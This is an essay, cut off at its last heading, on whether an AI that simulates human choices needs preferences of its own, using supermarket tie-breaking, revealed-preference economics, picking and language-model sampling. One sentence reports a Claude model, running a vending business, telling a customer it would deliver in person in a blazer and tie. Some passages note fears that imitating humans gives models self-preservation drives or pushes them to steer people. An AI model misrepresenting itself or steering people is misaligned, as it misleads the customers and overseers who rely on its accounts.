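# Whether simulating human behaviour requires an AI system to have preferences

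## What it means to prefer, to select and to simulate

People constantly pick one of several options that would suit them equally well, and an AI system that simulates human behaviour has to do the same. This raises the question of whether such a system needs preferences of its own, which draws on decision theory, the study of language models and AI safety.

Suppose a language model, a program that continues text, is given the opening of a story in which Anna is in a supermarket and needs a can of tomato soup. Two cans with the same label, price and date stand side by side on the shelf. The model writes that she takes the one on the left. This raises three questions: whether Anna prefers the left can, whether the model does, and whether a system that can write this scene, with either can chosen, must prefer anything at all. These questions are easy to confuse, but a yes to one does not guarantee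 a yes to the next.

### Three senses of preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. The ranking is the agent's own, and it differs from a belief about facts because it concerns value. Philosophers and economists disagree about what such a ranking consists of.

On the most minimal reading, a preference is a pattern in behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Under the simplest such rule, X counts as at least as good as Y for an agent who has ever taken X when Y was available, and as strictly better if the agent has also never taken Y when X was available. If today's visit is the only record, Anna strictly prefers the left can. If she takes the right-hand can next week, she counts as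 indifferent. Under a looser, statistical version, the model would also have a preference if it wrote "left" in 900 of 1,000 runs of the scene.

Behaviour alone can mislead about preferences, though, because it also depends on beliefs. In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), the philosopher Francesco Guala describes two men who go to the restaurant Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than its rival, Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. They make the same choice despite opposite preferences. Guala concludes that a preference is a disposition that works together with beliefs, and that very different mechanisms can realise it, including a human brain and a committee's procedures. In this second sense, Anna prefers the left can only if something about her would steer her towards it in other circumstances. If someone swaps the cans while she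 looks away and she reaches left again, she may have a disposition towards the left side of shelves, but she has none towards that can.

The dispositional reading allows machines to have preferences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies it to language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. One agent in a simulated town started with a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It then met every resident, invited them and asked which activities they would like, which is roughly what a being that wanted the party would do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) also use the dispositional sense in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They report that 20 language models have preferences, meaning stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of task, and they had the models actually perform the tasks.

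A preference in the third sense is a felt attitude, a liking that is consciously experienced. Few philosophers would now define preference this way, since most, as Guala notes, have given up identifying mental states by their experiential content. But feeling matters a great deal to whether a system can suffer, and evidence that a system has a disposition does not settle whether it feels anything. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews studies that examine the internal states of language models for valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. The states these studies identify meet some very weak conditions for valence, but they could instead be judgements or something closer to desires or preferences.

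So someone could say without contradiction that the model prefers "left", using "prefer" to mean a pattern in its output, and that Anna prefers neither can, using it to mean a disposition. They could also consistently hold that no feeling occurs anywhere in the process.

### Preferences about text and preferences about the world

It also matters what a preference is about. Economists usually describe people as ranking goods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is ambiguous. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter, because she cares about the result.

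The same question arises for a language model's output. A system might rank "left" above "right" as the next word of a story but have no ranking of what happens after someone reads it. Or it might prefer more soup to be sold, and write Anna's scene to bring that about. AI safety researchers worry mostly about the second kind of preference. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor disinterested if its makers have given it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. A disinterested predictor may still have strong tendencies in its wording. Even a high probability for a word need not be a preference about wording, since on its face it is an estimate of how texts in fact continue.

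### Indifference and incomparability

Anna's cans are a case of indifference: she ranks them as exactly equal. In the usual notation A ∼ B stands for indifference and A ≻ B for a preference for A. Indifference is itself a ranking, and a precise one, so there is a test for it. Put a five-cent coupon on the left can and call the result A+. Anna prefers A+ to A. If A and B really are equal for her, the coupon must also tip the balance against B:

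A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B together imply A+ ≻ B.

Some pairs of options fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts an example of Joseph Raz's, in which a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. Yet a slightly improved legal career does not become better than the musical one either, as it would have to if the two had been equal. Where a person has no ranking between two options, they are incomparable for that person, and a small improvement to one need not decide anything. (The encyclopedia's own word for cases like Raz's is "incommensurable".)

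Not everyone accepts this reading. Some philosophers think that one career is better or that the two are equal, but that we don't know which. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness, like the vagueness that leaves it unsettled whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. A chooser can also fail the test because of coarse perception. Suppose the smallest difference in value that Anna can notice is one unit, and three soups are worth 0, 0.9 and 1.5 units to her. She notices that the third is better than the first, but she can't tell the second from either of them, even though all three sit on a single scale. A failed bonus test is therefore evidence of incomparability, but not proof.

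In both conditions the chooser's ranking leaves open which option to take, which raises an old worry that the chooser cannot act. The standard illustration is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that starves midway between two identical piles of hay because it has no reason to go to either. The donkey is mockingly named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher who never told the story but did think that the will, faced with two equal goods, can only suspend judgement until circumstances change. Al-Ghazali had already argued that action does not need a preference. He said that a man who wants a date and has two similar ones in front of him will surely take one, because the will can distinguish between similar things. Leibniz later argued that we always have a preference, because the balance is never exact and perceptions too faint to notice always incline us one way.

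### What a language model does

A language model has a way out that the donkey lacked, because of how it produces text. Developers first train a neural network on an enormous quantity of writing, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and these probabilities together are its predictive distribution. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, usually by minimising the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. Suppose half of all comparable passages continue with "left" and half with "right". If the network gives "left" a probability of q and "right" a probability of 1 − q, the average penalty is −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = ½, so the best predictor of Anna's hand gives left and right equal probability.

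*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a language model's network outputs only a distribution over possible next tokens, and a separate step, sampling, selects one of them. That token joins the text, and the network computes a new distribution. Repeating this process traces one path through a tree of possible continuations. A user can return to an earlier fork and sample again, and the simulated character may then choose differently.

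The sampling rule affects what an observer sees. Suppose the network gives "left" a probability of 0.48 and "right" 0.47, with the rest spread over other words. Sampling at random from these probabilities produces "left" about 48% of the time, while always choosing the most likely token produces it every time. An observer who infers preferences from behaviour would find almost no preference between the two words in the first case and a completely firm one in the second, even though the network is the same.

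A network with only this training is a base model. To predict well, it has to learn a good deal about people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present a story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that generating this text requires a model of what Linda and David believe, intend and desire, and of the story's implied author.

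Developers can turn a base model into a crude assistant by giving it the transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant to continue. Usually they also post-train it, using dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the network so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues hold that the post-trained model still generates a character, the Assistant, much as the base model generates David. During prediction training, the network's output scores well if it matches existing text, but in post-training it can score well because someone liked it. Bengio and colleagues think this pushes the model towards outputs that steer people.

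### Predicting, imitating and acting as a person

"Simulating Anna" can mean several tasks. To predict her is to make a statement about what she will do. Machine learning researchers often do so with a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss and criticise:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The probability of a choice c rises with its expected utility E[U(c)], a number for how much Anna values what it leads to, and β measures how reliably she takes the better option. Two identical cans have the same utility, so each gets a probability of one half whatever β is. The formula attributes preferences to Anna but has no term for those of whoever does the calculation. It also gives every option a single number, so it cannot mark two options as incomparable.

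To imitate Anna is to produce the sort of thing she would produce. "Fifty-fifty" is a good forecast of which can she will take, but it doesn't imitate her, because she takes only one. Sampling from the forecast imitates her by producing a single choice.

Finally, a user can ask a post-trained model to act as Anna, perhaps with access to her account at an online grocer, where "left" adds soup to her real shopping basket. These tasks overlap in practice. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that was supposed to run a vending-machine business but behaved like a human shopkeeper in a story, telling a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

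Writers on the subject have taken five broad positions. Some hold that every selection reveals a preference, so whatever produced "left" ranked it above "right", and a system that writes the scene has preferences. Others hold that one can pick, which means selecting an option without preferring it to the rest. Some who study language models attribute preferences to simulated characters such as Anna, but not to the simulator, which is the trained model and sampling procedure that generate her. Some AI safety researchers reply that a system that learns to imitate people is likely to take on human drives, including self-preservation. Bengio and colleagues share that fear and propose training a predictor in a way that takes no account of how its predictions affect the world. They expect that such a predictor would be very unlikely to develop preferences.

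## The view that every selection reveals a preference

The simplest of the five positions is that anything that selects has preferences. The idea comes from economics, and "preference" here means a pattern in behaviour. Part of the appeal is that applying the idea doesn't require looking inside a mind, so it covers a shopper, a committee and a language model alike.

### Revealed and demonstrated preference

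Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, subject to a condition now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she must not buy B on another day when she could have afforded A. Suppose soup costs $1 and bread $2, and Anna spends $10 on two cans and four loaves. Four cans and two loaves would have cost only $8, so she has revealed a preference for the first bundle. The next week the two prices swap, and she spends $10 on four cans and two loaves, although her old bundle would now cost $8. No single ranking on which more food is better produces both purchases. Because Samuelson's theory assumes that Anna's ranking stays the same from week to week, it can turn out to be wrong about her, which is a point in its favour.

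A stricter version, from the Austrian school, drops that assumption. The school deduces economic laws from the idea of purposeful action. Rothbard argues in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) that a choice demonstrates a preference only at the moment of choosing. A man who spends an hour at a concert instead of a film ranked the concert higher at that time. If he chooses the film tomorrow, his ranking has changed, which is not irrational.

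On this account, nobody can demonstrate indifference by acting. A man who doesn't care whether he uses 5.1 or 5.2 ounces of butter will have no occasion to act on the difference. Buridan's ass can choose either of two bales of hay or starve, and it ranks starving last. If the bales are equally attractive, the ass will let something like a coin flip decide, and Rothbard holds that the flip then establishes a preference. He also denies that someone who takes each of two options half the time has revealed indifference, because that again assumes a ranking that stays constant over time.

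Sampling from a language model is also a kind of coin flip. If the network gives "left" a probability of 0.48 and the random number selects it, then by Rothbard's reasoning the draw establishes a preference for "left", and the next run may establish the opposite one. But Rothbard limits his claim to action, meaning behaviour with a purpose, which he contrasts with the movements of stones and planets. He needs this contrast to answer a charge of circularity from the economist Alan Sweezy, who had complained that "each individual acts as he desires" means no more than "each individual acts as he acts". Rothbard replies that action by its nature has a desire behind it, so we need observation only to learn which desire it was. This reply assumes that the thing under discussion acts for a purpose, which is part of what people dispute about language models.

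Most economists make only the weaker claim that the chosen option is at least as good as the rest. O'Neill (2010), in *Choice and Indifference*, defends this claim with a borrowed example in which a mother sees her sons Peter and Paul drowning and can reach only one of them. Her saving Peter rules out a preference for saving Paul, but she may well love the two equally. She acts because she would rather lose one son than both. On this reading, Anna's reaching for the left can shows only that she did not prefer the right one.

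### What makes two cans the same good

In 1977 the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the Austrians' own theory needs indifference. They accept the law of diminishing marginal utility, which says that the more units of a good someone has, the less she values each additional one. Anna, for example, values a fifth can of tomato soup less than the first. But the law applies only to units of the same good. If the fifth item is a can opener, she might value it more than the four cans. So the Austrians have to say what makes two things units of the same good, and Nozick's answer was that people are indifferent between them.

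Under the law of diminishing marginal utility, each unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Wysocki (2021), in *The problem of indifference and homogeneity in Austrian economics*, argues against defending this law by defining units of the same good as units that obey it. The law would then be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about soup or people.

Several Austrian economists replied to Nozick. Walter Block has held since 1980 that people are indifferent between units before they act but never while they act, and he repeats this in *Rejoinder to Machaj on Indifference* (2009). In his example, a man with a hundred pounds of butter regards them all as interchangeable. When he sells one, the butter he keeps and the butter he gives up become two commodities, and he prefers to keep the former. O'Neill objects that this reverses cause and effect. Preferences were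 supposed to explain choices, but here the choice produces the preference, although neither the butter nor the man's needs have changed. If O'Neill is right, it is hard to see what the preference adds to the report that the man sold that particular pound.

Mateusz Machaj instead defines two objects as the same good if they can serve the same end, so physically identical objects can be different goods. For a woman, her engagement ring is a different good from an identical ring that a stranger gives her. Machaj thinks this definition makes the economists' notion of indifference unnecessary. O'Neill accepts the definition but draws the opposite conclusion, because if two cans serve Anna's needs equally well, she is indifferent between them and still takes one.

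Machaj's definition also depends on how finely one may describe an end. If "having the left-hand can" counts as an end, no two cans serve the same end, and every object in the shop is a separate good. Wysocki and Block (2018) discuss this as a triviality objection and suggest an improvement to the definition.

Hans-Hermann Hoppe replies by redescribing the act. Someone who walks to Hyde Park has to start with one foot, but unless he had a particular foot in mind, starting with the left is not part of what he chose. Similarly, the mother who loves her sons equally chose to rescue a son, and it happened to be Peter. Hudik (2011), in *A Note on Nozick's Problem*, makes a related proposal. He agrees with Nozick that nobody can define a stock of a good without indifference, but argues that the indifference can be included in the description of the options. Anna's options are then "a can of this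 soup" and "no can", and she strictly prefers the first.

This keeps every choice tied to a strict preference but gives up the claim that every selection reveals one. On this view, Anna did not choose to reach left, so her reaching left reveals nothing about what she prefers. Others go further and say that she selects the left can without preferring it. The Austrians still disagree about the matter. Block (2022) answered Wysocki's defence of Hoppe point by point, and Wysocki (2024) replied, though the two agree that nobody can demonstrate indifference in action.

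### A reward for every pattern of choice

A more general version of the view makes no appeal to purpose, and it also covers systems that select at random. Suppose a system selects option x with probability p(x). Give each option a reward r(x), a number for how much the system values it. Suppose also that the system values spreading its selections around. The usual measure of spread is entropy, H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x), which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Any way q of distributing the selections then gets a score:

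F(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) + H(q)

Whatever p is, as long as every option has some chance, one can find rewards under which p gets the highest possible score. The rewards are r(x) = ln p(x). Putting them into the formula gives

F(q) = Σ q(x) ln p(x) − Σ q(x) ln q(x) = Σ q(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only when t = 1. Setting t = p(x)/q(x) gives

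F(q) ≤ Σ q(x) [p(x)/q(x) − 1] = Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) = 1 − 1 = 0

So no distribution q scores above zero, and q scores exactly zero only if p(x)/q(x) = 1 for every option, which means that q is p. The system's own distribution, p, therefore already gets the highest possible score under these rewards.

Suppose that over many visits Anna takes the left can 60% of the time. Her rewards are then ln 0.6, about −0.511, for the left can and ln 0.4, about −0.916, for the right. The minus signs don't matter, because adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing about which distribution is best. What matters is the gap of 0.405 in favour of the left. The scores for some ways of shopping are:

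| Share of left cans | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.714 | 0.693 | −0.020 |
| 60% | −0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.551 | 0.325 | −0.226 |
| 100% | −0.511 | 0 | −0.511 |

Always going left would earn Anna the most reward, but she would lose all the entropy. Her actual 60% is the best compromise.

A language model that samples from its predictive distribution behaves as though it valued each token by the logarithm of its probability and also valued entropy, meaning randomness in its choices. A model that always takes the most likely token fits the same token rewards if it gives entropy no weight. Someone who thinks that language models have preferences could therefore say that the preference is the same under both sampling rules, even if it looks faint under one and firm under the other. Researchers have used this link between probabilities and rewards to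 recover rewards from language models, which is relevant to whether imitating people gives a model preferences.

The derivation proves that a description in terms of preferences always exists. Contrary to Rothbard, it even allows for indifference, since a shopper who goes left half the time gets equal rewards for both cans. But it does not prove that the description adds any information. The rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities, so the gap of 0.405 between them only lets us recover the 60% we started with. If Anna goes left 70% of the time next year, a new pair of rewards will fit her just as perfectly. A loaded die that lands on six half the time also maximises expected reward plus entropy, with a reward of ln ½ for a six, but describing it this way adds nothing to what we already knew about the die.

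### The charge of triviality

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point about utility functions, which assign a utility to each outcome. He was responding to the argument that a very capable system will avoid contradictory choices and must therefore behave as if it maximises some utility function. Any system behaves this way, because a utility function can assign 1 to every complete history of the world in which the system does exactly what its program dictates at every step, and 0 to every other history. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Knowing only that an AI system maximises some utility function therefore gives us no reason to expect it to gather resources or resist being switched off, because the twitching robot maximises one too.

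An Austrian might answer that prediction is the wrong test. Guido Hülsmann, who also replied to Nozick, complains in *Why Austrian Economics Is More Reality-Based than the Neoclassical Approach* (1999) that economists now judge theories only by their predictive power, when a theory should also be realistic. But the charge of triviality does not depend on caring only about prediction. If the same kind of description would have fitted equally well had Anna gone right, the description does not explain why she went left.

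### Many preferences behind the same behaviour

Another problem is that too many preferences fit Anna's choices. In the formula from the previous section, P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]), her 60% fixes only the product of β, her reliability, and the gap in utility between the cans. That product must be 0.405. The gap could be 0.405 with β at 1, or 4.05 with β at 0.1. It could even be −0.405 with β at −1, which would mean that she values the right can more but tends to take whatever she values less.

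Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalised the problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They start from a person's policy, the complete rule for what she does in every situation, and split it into a reward R, which encodes what she wants, and a planner P, which turns wants into actions. Many pairs of R and P produce the same policy. Anna may want soup and be good at getting it, or want to avoid soup and be exactly as bad at avoiding it. She may also want nothing and follow the policy anyway, or want only to obey the policy and do so perfectly. These versions of Anna behave identically in every possible situation, so no further observation of her behaviour can tell them apart. Further observation could distinguish Vincent from Tony, the two men at the Bella Napoli, because they would act differently as soon as Tony learned that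 the other restaurant was open.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't help. The simplest explanation here is the one that the shortest computer program can express. The strange pairs take only a few more symbols to write down than the policy itself. The sensible pair has to contain more, such as the information that Anna makes a mistake when an irrelevant number raises the price she will pay, but not when she pays extra for better-tasting chocolate. A search for the simplest pair is therefore likely to find a strange one, and an AI system that pursued the resulting reward could do Anna a great deal of harm.

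Critics reply that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and one could construct equally simple but absurd pairs there, such as an empty beginning and a law that everything that happened will happen. The critics add that the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If Anna's brain contains something like goals and a method of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour may use both. The strange pairs would then have to include that program and add something to it.

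The reply does identify a weakness in the argument, since Armstrong and Mindermann have a much stronger case that the strange pairs are simple than that the sensible one is complex. But even if the sensible pair were the simplest, the pair with both signs reversed would be only slightly longer, and a few extra symbols are a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants something or wants to avoid it.

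Another suggestion is to use what people say about themselves, for example that they would be exercising now if they were more rational. This adds evidence, but speaking is also behaviour, and we can infer preferences from it only if we assume that people are mostly sincere and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some assumptions of this kind have to come from outside the observations. This matters to someone who wants to satisfy Anna's preferences, but a program that only forecasts her shopping can do so from the policy alone, without determining what she wants.

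### Preference as a stance

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) argues that there is no fact of the matter about which preferences an agent has. On his view, someone who says that Anna prefers soup is interpreting her for some purpose. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For example, someone about to play Go against AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, can predict the result without knowing the code by assuming that AlphaZero is trying to win. For predicting where a planet will be next month, physics works better than the intentional stance.

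Dennett adopts the intentional stance to predict behaviour. Armstrong wants to find out what people prefer so that an AI system could satisfy it, and he argues that an interpretation that is good for one purpose need not be good for the other. The two purposes seem to go together because people evolved to understand others by modelling them on themselves. "Thor is angry" strikes people as a simpler account of lightning than electromagnetism, although it would take far longer to explain to anything without a human psychology. For the same reason, it seems obvious that Anna wants her soup. Armstrong accepts that his argument implies a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly, conclude that they are always fully rational, and not be wrong.

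If he is right, we can't say whether a language model prefers "left" until someone specifies what the attribution is for. The same applies to Anna, which is harder to accept because most people think she either wants the soup or doesn't. One could resist this conclusion by looking at the mechanism as well as the behaviour. Armstrong was responding to a commenter who suggested that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who is systematically bad at pursuing bad ones. The 2018 result does not rule this out, because it represents a person only as a rule that turns situations into actions.

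### What a preference may be about

Attributing to AlphaZero a wish to win is informative because the wish concerns only how the game ends. Anyone who does so can expect the program to avoid obvious blunders, even in positions nobody has seen before. The rewards in the log p derivation support no such prediction, because they can attach to anything, including the mere fact that the system selected one option over another. The view is informative only if it specifies in advance what preferences may be about.

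If preferences can concern only a can's label, price and date, Anna's two cans have the same reward, and she should take each half the time. If she takes the left one 60% of the time, something other than her preferences must explain it, perhaps that she is left-handed. Suppose instead that preferences can also concern the side of the shelf. The gap of 0.405 is then a difference in reward between the two sides, and Anna should still go left 60% of the time after someone swaps the cans. If a third can is placed between them and the rewards for left and right stay the same, she should keep taking the left and right cans in a ratio of three to two. For example, if she takes the middle can half the time, she should take the left one 30% of the time and the right one 20%. If she took the left and right cans 25% of the time each, this hypothesis would be wrong.

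When a model writes a scene in which a character takes one of two cans, a high probability for "left" might express a preference about wording. To test for a preference about the world, an observer would have to change the consequences of the word while leaving the story as it was, for instance by telling the model that a real shop will restock whichever can the character takes. If the probabilities stay the same, writing "left" is no sign that the model prefers either can to be restocked.

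## The view that one can select without preferring

Hoppe defended the link between choice and preference by saying that Anna chose a can of soup, and that reaching left was not part of that choice. Yet she reached left while awake and in control. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this kind of act "picking" in their essay "Picking and Choosing" (1977). On their account, a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine which option she takes, and picks when she is indifferent between the options but takes one anyway.

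"Preference" here means a disposition that guides behaviour. If it meant only a pattern in behaviour, someone who always happened to pick the left can would prefer it by definition. The word "picking" also applies to a person who has no ranking of two options, because a difference in preference doesn't determine that person's selection either.

### How a picker gets to one act

Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, gives the example of a bowl of identical candies from which you may take only one. You would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a candy but no reason to take any particular one. She agrees with Leibniz that a choice needs a reason. Leibniz concluded that perfect indifference never occurs, but she concludes that indifferent people do something other than choose.

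The 1977 essay treats supermarket shelves as a standard case of picking. Champagne (2015) points out in *Don't Be an Ass* that, although shops pay attention to where products stand, nothing in physics prevents two soup cans from being equally far from a customer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks that people also pick online and even in the voting booth, and that an advantage of picking is that it is easier than choosing. Picks are not always trivial, since the mother who saved Peter rather than Paul had to pick.

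On Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's account, roughly stated, a person picking between equal options works for a moment like a chance device. Her attention settles haphazardly on one option, and nothing stops her from taking it, because she would be content with it and no other option is better.

One might object that Anna's attention must have settled on the left can for some reason. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that one option may stand out to the eye. Champagne rejects this because he thinks that adding such a cause turns picking back into choosing, and he would rather credit people with a separate power to pick. But a cause need not be a reason. Sunlight on the left can may explain why Anna reaches for it without making her think it is any better. Stone (2011) takes this view in *The Concept of Picking*, describing the picker as falling back on a causal process that has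 nothing to do with reasons. His account requires no separate power to pick, so it could apply to a machine.

Stone also separates picking from three things that resemble it. Someone who tosses a coin hands the decision to a procedure, and she may well have a reason for using it, such as fairness when two shoppers want the last can. She still has to assign heads to one of the shoppers, and she will probably do that by picking. Someone who acts on a hunch can't state her reason, but the hunch may be a response to a real difference, as when a chess player feels that a move is wrong before she can say why. Similarly, *The Act of Choice* argues that people often have to choose before they can judge what is best, and that this differs from random picking because they frequently use abilities in doing so. Finally, a brute desire for the left can has no reason behind it, but it favours that can,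 whereas a picker has no such desire. A later paper, *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone 2014), counts picking as one of four ways to proceed when reasons run out, along with randomising, deferring the decision and judging.

Picking and randomising are hard to distinguish in a language model, because its developers have built random sampling into it. If its network has no preference between "left" and "right", a random number determines which one it outputs. This is a causal process unrelated to reasons, which is all that Stone's description requires.

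Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also suggest that picking may underlie choosing. One argument for this is a regress. Suppose Anna chooses tomato soup because she prefers it to mushroom. If she also chose that preference, she must have done so on the basis of a further preference, and so on without end. At some point she must rely on preferences she did not choose. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that she picked them. She may have grown up with them, or have them because of how her tongue works. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that carrying out almost any choice involves some picking, as when Anna chooses soup and then has to take one of the cans.

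### Telling the cases apart by repeated behaviour

If Anna takes the left can once, we can't see whether she picked it or chose it, but watching her over repeated visits can help distinguish the two. Suppose she takes tomato soup on half of her visits and mushroom on the other half. If she always takes tomato soup with a coupon over the same soup without one, but on many visits still takes mushroom over tomato with the coupon, she was not indifferent between tomato and mushroom.

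An observer can also use coupons to distinguish a habit from a weak preference. If Anna takes the can on the left 60% of the time just because her left hand is free, the habit only breaks ties, and any coupon for the can on the right should override it. If she slightly prefers the left side of the shelf, a small enough coupon will not change her choice.

In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) turn this kind of reasoning into general tests. They start from the probability P(x, S) that a person chooses option x from a menu S, and ask what kind of ranking could explain the whole set of probabilities.

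Random choice can come from indifference only if there is a complete ranking for which an option has some chance of being chosen from a set exactly when it is among the best options in that set. It can come from indecisiveness if the ranking has gaps and an option has some chance of being chosen exactly when nothing in the set ranks above it. In a ranking with gaps, two options count as equal only if they compare in the same way with every third option. The coupon test applies this condition with the couponed can as the third option.

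Experimentation means that a person knows what she likes best but occasionally tries something else. For her choices to count as experimentation, her ranking of the options must be complete, the options she chooses most often must be the best ones, and she must choose a better option at least as often as a worse one.

Ok and Tserenjigmid illustrate the tests with three options, x, y and z. The table gives the proportion of times a person takes the first option in each pair.

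| Pattern | x or y | x or z | y or z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, both beat z | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Lopsided split, both beat z | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Even split, only y beats z | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The top row fits someone who is indifferent between x and y and likes z less. The bottom row cannot come from indifference, because someone indifferent between x and y and between x and z would also be indifferent between y and z, but this person always takes y over z. The bottom row fits Anna if x is mushroom soup, y is tomato with a coupon and z is plain tomato.

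The middle row passes the test for indifference because the test depends only on whether a probability is above zero. Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more likely that this person prefers x and occasionally slips or has a change of mood, so they treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for indifference. This weakness is serious for any system that gives every option some chance, because such a system automatically passes as indifferent between all its options, including a word it produces almost always and one it produces once in a million runs. The test for experimentation does better here because it uses the order of the probabilities.

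Experimentation and indecisiveness can also lead to different choices. Imagine a shopper who ranks mushroom soup above tomato and tomato above lentil, and who takes the best soup on the shelf 90% of the time and the second best 10% of the time. She sometimes takes lentil when there is only one other soup, but never when all three are there, because lentil is then third. If she were merely indecisive, sometimes choosing lentil from each pair would mean that she ranks neither of the other soups above it, so she should still sometimes take it from the full shelf.

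None of these tests rules out the Austrian reply that the ranking itself changes. Suppose Anna values plain tomato soup at 5 units and tomato with the coupon at 5.05, while her taste for mushroom varies evenly from day to day between 0 and 10. She will take mushroom over plain tomato 50% of the time and over couponed tomato 49.5% of the time, though she always takes couponed over plain. These frequencies nearly match the bottom row of the table, yet on any given day she has a complete ranking. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove more generally that a standard model, in which each option's value is a fixed number plus random noise, always passes their test for indecisiveness. Showing that Anna has no ranking therefore requires evidence other than the frequency of her choices.

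### Experiments that let people decline to choose

Some such evidence comes from what people do when they are free to take nothing, which most laboratory experiments don't allow. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, had trouble deciding and left with neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews to test the effect of forcing people to choose. Participants saw 26 menus, one for each combination of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but features that were hard to compare; for example, one was wireless but came from a little-known brand. Some participants had to select a headset from every menu, while the others could also answer "I'm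 not choosing now".

Afterwards the experimenters drew one menu at random for each participant, who then had to select a headset from it. One participant in four won the headset she selected. A winner who had deferred at that menu lost £1 of her starting money in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while a winner who switched from the headset she had originally selected lost £4 or £6. Deferring therefore cost an unsure participant less than switching later would, but it wasted money if she already knew what she wanted.

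About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on roughly 12 of the 26 menus. The researchers then looked for contradictions, in which someone's selections ranked one headset above a second and also, directly or through other headsets, the second above the first. Of the 128 people who had to choose, 57% never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of the 154 who could defer. The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are pooled (p = 0.018) but not in either one alone.

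The 14-point gap probably overstates the effect, because people who make fewer selections have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who select at random but skip the same menus as the real participants. About 10% of them were fully consistent, compared with almost none of the simulated people who had to choose from every menu. Subtracting these rates leaves 61% for people who could skip menus and 57% for those who could not, a gap of four points.

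A personality questionnaire given at the end provides better evidence. Among people who had to choose from every menu, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the most indecisive third. They all faced the same menus, so skipping hard ones can't explain the difference. We would expect this difference if some people have no ranking of certain headsets and select haphazardly when they have to. When people could defer, 78% of the most indecisive third and 72% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, though skipped menus may partly explain why the indecisive group did as well.

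Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferring does not prove that someone lacks a ranking. In the first experiment, people could try the headsets before the final selection, so some may have paid to learn more. In the second, they received no new information and deferred about as often, perhaps to put off the effort of choosing. A further experiment by the same team, with money lotteries instead of headsets, found no overall difference in consistency.

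Costa-Gomes and colleagues also describe a design by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) that combines deferral with the coupon test. Participants could commit now to either a slightly improved lottery or a slightly improved sum of cash, or wait a week and then choose between the unimproved versions. An indifferent person should take one of the improvements at once. Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpret waiting as a sign that the person could not compare the lottery with the cash.

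Elisa Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) let people have a random device choose between two bets for them, and half did so more than once. About half of these repeat users were never willing to pay for the device, which is consistent with having no preference between the bets. Roughly a third were always willing to pay a little, so they seem to have valued the randomness itself. In another experiment, Bouacida recorded all the options each person found acceptable and found that indifference was widespread. A model that allowed for incomplete preferences explained no more of the choices than the classical model did. The evidence that people often pick is therefore stronger than the evidence that they often do so because they cannot compare the options.

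### How tossing a coin can lose money

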